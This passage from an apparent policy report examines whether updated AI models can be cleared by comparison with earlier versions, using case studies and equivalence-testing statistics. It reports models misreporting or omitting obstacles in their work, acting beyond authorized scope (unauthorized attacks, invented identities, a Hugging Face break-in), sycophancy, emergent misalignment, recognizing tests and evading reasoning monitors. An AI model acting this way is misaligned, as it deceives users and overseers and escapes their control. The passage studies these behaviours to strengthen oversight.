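The clause can therefore clear some successors, but only if they are about as capable as the reference model, or less capable, in the area of the risk. A new version that is faster, more polite or better at translation might qualify for the risk of cyberattacks. One that is much better at programming probably wouldn't, because programming skill helps with hacking. Developers mostly release successors because they are more capable, so the clause will be of little use for new flagship models. A developer could still use it for any risks that the new training didn't affect.

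A 510(k) has no such limit. The FDA can clear a device that performs better than its predicate, since better performance is usually good for patients. With an AI model, an improvement may itself be the hazard, so a rule that copied the FDA's "as safe and effective" standard would have to separate the abilities that customers want from those that could do harm. The European clause does this by limiting the comparison to benchmarks relevant to each risk.

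### The same weights with weaker safeguards

Could Anthropic have used Fable 5.1 as the reference for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but more permissive safeguards?

Under the code's glossary, "model" in most of the chapter covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. When a developer compares models, however, the word refers to a single version, so identical weights are not enough. Proper testing would give the two versions the same capability scores, but weaker filters are a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. The comparison would fail unless Anthropic could show that vetting its customers made up for the missing filters.

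The opposite comparison, with Mythos 5.1 as the reference, is easier to justify on safeguards, but the developer must account for a much larger group of users. A developer might not need the clause in either case, because it could assess the two as versions of one model and describe the differences in a single report. External evaluators would then test the model with its safeguards at their weakest, which is a better check on Mythos 5.1 than comparing it with the more restricted version.

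### Who decides

A device maker has to wait for the FDA's decision. Under the European clause, the developer itself decides, then explains its decision to the AI Office and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

The AI Office may not even have the explanation on release day. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send a shorter report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The shorter report must include the reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable, which would probably mention the comparison, but the formal justification for using the clause can be left for the full report.

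The AI Office can challenge the decision afterwards. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. She worries that the Office has to enforce concepts that developers still partly define themselves, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She doesn't discuss the clause, but "minor", "material" and "negligible" are good examples of such concepts. She proposes a public taxonomy of developers' choices, which would at least show outsiders how each developer had interpreted these words.

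Staffing limits how many of these decisions the Office can check. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs called on the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but each company may sell several models, and each model has at least four risks.

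### Writing the clause into a company's rules

Signatories must adopt a written framework for managing systemic risk. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes a section on similarly safe models. The template is written in the voice of an imaginary developer, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code.

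Most of the section follows the code closely. The developer promises to check for new risk scenarios, higher benchmark scores and other known changes. It will record the evidence for each decision in its reports and find a new reference model within six months if the old one loses its status. It will do a full assessment of any risk for which the new model doesn't qualify.

The template is more lenient than the code in two ways. First, it would allow "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a qualifying model stays within established bounds, and less monitoring after release. Samwald and colleagues excuse the developer from giving outside evaluators access after release, but not from monitoring the model itself. Second, the template has the developer reconsider a reference model because of "post-deployment monitoring or incident reports", whereas under the code any reasonable grounds are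 enough. If university researchers published a new way around the model's safeguards, a developer that followed the template literally might not reconsider the model until someone had used the method.

The template doesn't specify which benchmarks count or how much higher a score may be. Its general section on testing suggests benchmarks such as Cybench for hacking and the Virology Capabilities Test for biology, but METR cautions that benchmark scores don't clearly show whether a model could cause real-world harm. A developer would have to choose the benchmarks and the allowed increase in scores before anyone could predict which models would pass.

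### Relying on earlier assessments without the clause

Developers can also reuse earlier work without claiming that a new model is similarly safe. Anthropic did this when it built on its latest risk report to assess Mythos 5.1 and rated the risk higher. This approach is more flexible than the European clause and works for a more capable successor, because the developer can keep the parts of the argument that still hold and replace the others. But it offers no clear test of when the old argument has stopped applying, whereas under the clause a higher score on one relevant benchmark can be enough to end the comparison.

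Developers can also use resemblance as a reason for caution. METR's template notes that the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (all released in 2025) treated their models as possibly capable of helping non-experts make biological weapons, and added safeguards. The template's imaginary developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks is just as dangerous, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This is much safer than using benchmarks to clear a model. If the scores are misleading, the developer has probably added safeguards to a harmless model, whereas under the clause it might have released a dangerous one with too little scrutiny.

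### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a ruling on the clause, so nobody outside the Commission knows how large an increase it would accept as minor.

The AI Office has started asking about the duties that the clause waives. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A developer that had skipped external evaluators because of the clause would presumably have to defend its safety comparison in its reply. The Commission hasn't named the companies it wrote to,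 although a senior commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Such requests come before formal proceedings and don't mean that anyone has broken the rules.

The Office is also working out who counts as a qualified external evaluator. In July it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organizations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the discussion. The Commission's later *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The Office could also interpret the clause, since the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it may issue guidance on concepts in the code. Guidance that set the benchmarks and margins would leave less of the decision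 to developers without making them wait for approval.

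## Small changes that sharply alter a model's behaviour

Small changes to AI models have sometimes had large effects on their behaviour. This matters for clearing a model by comparison, which assumes that a slightly changed version will behave much like its predecessor. The examples below involve a short period of extra training, a routine update, a few lines of instructions, a change of harness and a move from version 6 to version 6.1.

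### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

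The control experiments matter most for judging the size of a change. A model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a model trained on insecure code when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. Both insecure-code models learned to give much the same answers from a similar amount of training, but only the one whose users hadn't asked for insecure code went wrong. The most likely reason is that hiding a security hole from someone implies bad intent, while supplying one on request doesn't.

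*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the work that followed. Unlike a model that a user has jailbroken into complying with harmful requests, an emergently misaligned model may still refuse those requests while giving worse answers to broad questions about power, harm or society. A developer who only repeated the old refusal tests could therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

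The effect isn't limited to GPT-4o or to code. Other researchers produced it in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one case they needed only a single "rank-1 adapter", a small correction added to the existing weights. If $W$ is a table of weights in the network, the adapter replaces it with

$W' = W + ab^{\top}$,

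where $a$ and $b$ are two lists of numbers. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the lists contain 8,192 numbers between them, compared with nearly 17 million in the table, or about 0.05%.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns corresponding to badly behaved characters. One "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. On this account, the model had already learned to imitate such characters in pretraining and fine-tuning made it more likely to do so, which would explain why a small amount of training can change its behaviour so much.

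Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at *activations*, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes a prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in fairly similar directions, which fits the idea that the model learns something general from the narrow task. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well without the broad damage.

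The damage is uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning. This is promising for a regulator because it suggests that the reference model can help predict where its successors might go wrong. But the researchers made these predictions for models they had misaligned on purpose. Predicting whether an ordinary update will cause misbehaviour at all is a different and probably harder task.

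A little further training can also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop narrow training from changing a model's behaviour more broadly, using a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty discourages the model from changing answers that should stay the same. These methods help a developer who knows there is a problem or takes precautions, but a small update that causes damage may look no different from one that repairs it.

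These experiments show what can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has such effects, because no sensible developer would train its product on sabotaged code. Updates that developers actually made are better evidence.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in unusual detail how a developer reviews an update.

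Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI repeated some post-training, tested many minor adjustments separately and then combined them. During reinforcement learning, it scored the model's answers with several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful or safe, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

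The April update included several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people sometimes use to reward an answer for agreeing with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

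This is awkward for any rule that judges changes one at a time. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of signals,

$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$,

with weights that add up to 1. If the first signal holds sycophancy in check and starts with a weight of 0.6, five additions that each take away 0.05 will reduce it to 0.35. (These numbers are made up.) No single addition does much, but by the end the signals that favor agreeable answers may outweigh the one that opposes them.

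The update did well in most of OpenAI's review. Its results on the standard tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

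The only warning came from the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT develop over time.

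A reviewer who compared the new version with the old one would probably also have approved it. Both were built on the same pretrained model, the benchmark results were good, and the developer expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. Under the European clause, the requirement most likely to have stopped it was that there be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk had increased. A few testers' unease might have counted as such grounds, but a developer keen to release could easily have argued otherwise.

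OpenAI then changed its release process, and one of the lessons it listed was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

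By September 2026, the process had become stricter for the most capable models. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it.

### A few lines of instructions

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows that a system prompt can change a model's behavior within hours, without any training. The effect can also be harmful. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic comments on X and invoking Hitler, in some cases without any prompting from users.

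xAI blamed an update to code that ran before Grok produced its replies. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and caused the system to "deviate from its intended behavior". It made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones, and the instructions involved included a line about telling it "like it is", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. The code was live for 16 hours. xAI removed it, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new system prompt.

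The upstream code may not have been the only cause. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, which was written before xAI published its explanation, linked the posts to that line and thought Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

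These explanations are compatible, because an instruction's effect depends on the model that follows it. The same line could be harmless in a model with different training or no access to extremist posts. A regulator that had tested the weights under the old instructions would have learned little about how Grok would behave under the new ones.

Less dramatic edits can also have side effects. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude's quality to three product changes. One was an instruction to keep answers shorter, which had made the model worse at coding. The others were a lower default setting for how much the model reasons and a bug that cleared its memory in old sessions. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three.

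### One model in two harnesses

A harness can change what a model can do as much as a system prompt can change how it behaves. The clearest recent example involves GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it.

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the organization behind the benchmark published results for the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra had to write down whatever it wanted to remember and carry those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and used *compaction*, which summarizes the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for each reasoning setting (costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

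| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

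Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it was run in a different harness, with no change to its weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first at maximum effort.

The table also shows that the settings interact. In the Standard harness, reasoning effort could change the score by 45 points, but in the Provider Adapter it changed it by only about 3. A tester who changed one setting at a time, starting from the Provider Adapter, would conclude that reasoning effort hardly mattered.

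OpenAI had found a similar gap in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

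OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products, so the higher score may be closer to what customers get. ARC Prize now reports both scores, keeping the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies on the same terms.

Comparisons between versions can't be trusted if they mix scores from different harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. If two versions were closer together, the same mistake could hide a real difference or make equal versions look different.

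Puzzle games don't test dangerous abilities, and the gap would probably be smaller on short questions that need no memory. But hacking into a network is also a long task in which the attacker has to remember what has already failed. A regulator that assessed a model in a harness that retains little memory could badly underestimate what a customer could do with the same model in a better one.

### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.1

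OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, one month after GPT-6 Astra, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. It explained the decision mainly through a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

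In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions. It also continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

The improvement and the regression may have the same source. A model that has learned to push past obstacles will finish more tasks, but it may also treat a missing permission as an obstacle and act without authorization. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* described OpenAI's choice as between persistence and avoiding unauthorized actions, and Jain said the balance was hard to find. However, she had not settled on a cause, and OpenAI planned to investigate.

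OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and correct the deceptive behavior with reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This suggests the company thought the problem came from post-training. None of these press reports gives test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.1 Astra differed from GPT-6 Astra or how far it fell short.

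The next Astra to go on sale was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's figures, which compare it with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That is the right comparison for judging what customers will notice. If OpenAI had compared it with the shelved version, a modest recovery in honesty would have looked like progress.

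Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main safety results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section titled "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse, which Mowshowitz considers only a partial fix.

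Some other changes make the reassuring results harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each version, equal scores mean safety is getting worse. He may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognize a test and still behave the same way outside it. But equal scores are weaker evidence of equal behavior when the newer model is better at recognizing tests.

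### When two tests disagree

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was large, but tests of the change show how much a judgment about behavior depends on what the tester measures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on that incident, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

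The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a change in the other direction. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized software supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and in some runs it continued after testers had explicitly told it that unlisted targets were off limits, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

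Both results can be correct. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to try. The institute also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. Still, a developer allowed to choose its own test could present Astra as far safer than Sol, and a critic could use the other test to present it as several times worse.

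### How often this happens

Most updates probably don't cause trouble on this scale. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o before the withdrawal, and even GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did better overall than Mythos 5 in the company's behavioral audit. The cases described here attracted attention because something went wrong, and no one has counted the prompt edits and training runs that went smoothly.

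But even a low rate could add up. Suppose that 2% of apparently minor updates seriously change a model's behavior, and that a regulator exempts 50 such updates a year from review. On average, one of the 50 will seriously change the model's behavior, and the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The 2% and the 50 are illustrative, and a regulator would need real estimates before deciding how many updates it could safely exempt.

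Developers also caught some of these problems themselves. OpenAI noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o within days of release and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The second case is more encouraging, because OpenAI blocked a launch over the kind of dishonesty that it had mainly just tracked in its tests in early 2025. It did so by comparing the new version with its predecessor, as a regulator would under substantial equivalence.

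A problem found after release is easiest to correct when the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI could put the old GPT-4o back in about a day. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so the same mistake would be much harder to correct.

### Which measures of size are useful

A simple rule would clear any update that was small enough. A regulator could measure an update's size by the computation used in training, the distance the weights moved or the number of lines changed in the prompt. The rule would work only if an update that was small by the chosen measure always caused a small change in behaviour.

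Computation fails this test. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code took a tiny amount of computation compared with pretraining, and the control models used a similar amount without going wrong. Changing the harness needed no training. Computation at the time of use isn't a reliable measure either, since Astra's best score in the Provider Adapter cost about $7,000 less than its best score in the Standard harness. A very large training run is still a good reason to expect new abilities, so a regulator can use computation to decide when to worry, but not to show that an update is harmless.

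The distance between the old and new weights has a different flaw. If $\theta$ stands for the old weights, $\Delta$ for the change and $b$ for some measured behavior, then for a small enough change

$b(\theta + \Delta) - b(\theta) \approx \lVert \nabla b(\theta) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\varphi$.

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the distance the weights have moved, $\lVert \nabla b(\theta) \rVert$ is how sensitive the behavior is to the weights, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the change and the direction that affects the behavior most. A short step along that direction can alter the behavior far more than a long step at right angles to it, which has almost no effect. Estimating the effect of a change therefore requires the sensitivity and the angle as well as the distance, for every behavior that matters.

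Measuring the distance between weights also misses every change made outside them. These changes include prompts, harnesses and *activation steering*, in which someone adjusts the network's activations while it runs. The title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* indicates that steering can produce the same broad misbehavior as fine-tuning, even though the weights stay the same.

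Counting lines of prompt is the least useful of the three, because a line's effect depends on its content and on how the model responds to it. A developer could rewrite a page of formatting advice without any noticeable effect, whereas a line or two about political correctness or plain speaking may have been enough to change Grok.

The content of a change is a better guide to its risk than its size. A new reward signal, training that makes a model more persistent, or data in which the model deceives people should raise suspicion even when the change is small. Differences in activations may eventually help quantify that judgment, since researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in them. But reading those traces requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has yet shown that the traces can reliably distinguish harmless product updates from harmful ones.

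A regulator would therefore have to measure the behavior itself, by testing both versions in the same harness with enough trials to distinguish a real change from chance. It would also need people to explore the new version without a script, because in April 2025 testers' feeling that something was off was more accurate than the benchmark results.

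## How to test whether two model versions are equivalent

Suppose a tester puts 200 dangerous requests to a reference model and to a new version in the same harness. The reference model complies with two and the new version with five. A gap of three could easily be chance, so an ordinary significance test finds no reliable difference, but that doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 percentage point in the new version's favor to about 4 points against it, so the new version could be complying five times as often as the reference model.

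Treating "no significant difference" as "equivalent" also rewards poor testing, since a developer that runs fewer trials is less likely to find a difference. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new model's true score is 0.20 below the old one's, the largest acceptable drop is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm would release it about 56% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for a rule that requires the test to show that the drop is within the limit.

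Testing more areas can make the lenient rule worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that was slightly over the limit in one of 32 areas, with 512 examples in each. The lenient rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. When there was only one area to test, the lenient rule released it in 92.7% of trials. The rate rises with more areas because testers who run many tests usually require stronger evidence from each to avoid false alarms, which also makes real harm harder to detect. Releasing the simulated model would have done little damage because it was only just over the limit, but the earlier example shows that the lenient rule also releases models with much larger drops.

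### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The strict rule reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta$ be the new version's true result on some measure minus the reference model's, and let $m$ be the largest difference the regulator will accept. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least $m$, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it:

$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m$ against $H_1: |\Delta| < m$.

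The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

A *non-inferiority test* looks in one direction only, and $m$ is then called the non-inferiority margin. If a higher score is safer, as with the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, the score must not fall by $m$ or more:

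$H_0: \Delta \le -m$ against $H_1: \Delta > -m$.

For a hazardous capability, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, the score must not rise by $m$ or more:

$H_0: \Delta \ge m$ against $H_1: \Delta < m$.

Regulators can easily get the direction of the test wrong, because most software for comparing models treats a higher score as better. If they used it unchanged to test hacking ability, they would clear a new version for being better at hacking.

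One-sided tests suit most of a safety regulator's questions. But a large drop in a measured hazardous capability is still worth checking, because the model may be refusing the tasks or underperforming on purpose.

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models' safety results across harnesses, with a margin of 2 percentage points either way. ReAct, a simple harness, made a significant difference that was within the margin. Only 4 of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks passed the equivalence test. On BBQ, a test of social bias, two harnesses more elaborate than ReAct shifted the results by about 8 points.

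Choosing the margin $m$ requires a judgment about acceptable harm, which can't be derived from statistics. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The European clause on similarly safe models doesn't state its margins, and nobody can run either kind of test without a value for $m$.

### How many trials a comparison needs

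Suppose both versions fail at the same rate $p$, and the tester runs $n$ independent trials on each. To show that the new version's failure rate is not higher by $m$ or more, the tester needs roughly

$n = \dfrac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$.

With $z_\alpha = 1.645$, a version that is exactly $m$ worse has at most a 5% chance of passing. With $z_\beta = 0.842$, a version that is no worse has an 80% chance of passing (80% power).

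For a failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, each version needs about 4,900 trials. This margin is not especially strict, since it allows failures to increase by almost half. The same margin would be absurd for a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, because it would allow a fifty-fold increase. If the margin stays at half the failure rate, the number of trials grows about tenfold each time the failure becomes ten times rarer:

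| Failure rate | Margin (percentage points) | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | about 450 |
| 1% | 0.5 | about 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | about 49,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | about 495,000 |

Whether the last row is affordable depends on the trial. At one cent each, 495,000 short answers cost about $5,000. At $10 each, the same number of long tasks with tools costs nearly $5 million, and the tester has to pay that for both versions. (Both prices are made up.)

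These figures also assume that the new version is no worse than the old one. If its true failure rate were 1.25% instead of 1%, the tester would need about 22,000 trials per version to have the same chance of showing that the difference is within the 0.5-point margin.

If a model has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. This *rule of three* comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$, the failure rate at which a run with no failures would have a 5% chance of happening. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in one test therefore means little without the number of attempts. Fifty attempts would be more than enough to show an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, but the true failure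 rate could still be about 6%.

A tester can save many trials by giving both versions the same prompts. The number of prompts needed then depends on how often the versions disagree. If each fails on 1% of prompts and half of those failures are shared, they disagree on 1% of prompts, and about 2,500 prompts are enough instead of 4,900. The saving is larger when the versions are more alike.

But the trials have to be independent. A tester who writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 5,000 prompts but may learn little more from them than from the original 50. The prompts must also resemble the situations the regulator cares about, or the test will precisely measure something else.

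### Many measures and many candidates

If a version must pass a test on every measure, each test can keep the 5% error rate that a single test would use. Zhang and colleagues show that a version unsafe on one measure can be cleared only by wrongly passing the test for that measure, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are.

Requiring a new version to pass on every measure makes a safe version more likely to fail. With 80% power on each of ten independent measures, a version that is no worse on any of them passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 10,600 trials per version on each measure in the 1% example, more than twice as many as for a single measure.

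Trying several versions is a different matter. Developers train many candidates, and if they test all of them on the same data and submit one that passes, they may simply be picking the luckiest. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates brought this down to 3.0%. A developer can also choose a single candidate using separate data and then test it once. In either case, the regulator has to know how many candidates the developer tested, which is hard to check from outside. (Repeating the test down a chain of releases causes a further problem, because small permitted losses can add up.)

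### Benchmark averages hide changed answers

Two versions can get the same score on a benchmark while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied models compressed to use fewer computing resources, which are about as close to the original as a changed model gets. Across seven benchmarks and six compression methods, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

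Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out, even though there are more ways to get a question wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues found that models usually prefer their correct answers by a wider margin than their incorrect ones, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of the wrong answers, and some of those become correct.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons built from public records of individual answers. The typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites other work with similar results.

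Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual answers for the tasks it covered. He says the reported evidence doesn't support the claims, but he doesn't call any of them false.

Singh's sample-size tables show how many questions such evidence would require. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a typical comparison with a margin of 2 percentage points needs 2,164 questions if both models answer the same ones, and 7,727 if the tester ignores the pairing. Narrowing the margin to 1 point raises the first figure to 8,656. These sample sizes give 80% power in a one-sided test. In the two-sided equivalence test that Singh describes, they give only about 60% power by the usual approximation, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more questions.

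A changed answer is not always a safety problem. If a model sometimes gives one answer to a trivia question and sometimes another, it hardly matters which one a tester sees. A model that samples its answers at random will sometimes answer the same question differently, so a tester should run the reference model twice to see how much variation is normal. Refusals need more care, and someone has to read the answers that changed. A new version could have the same refusal rate as the old one even if it refuses 50 harmless requests that the old one answered and answers 50 dangerous ones that the old one refused.

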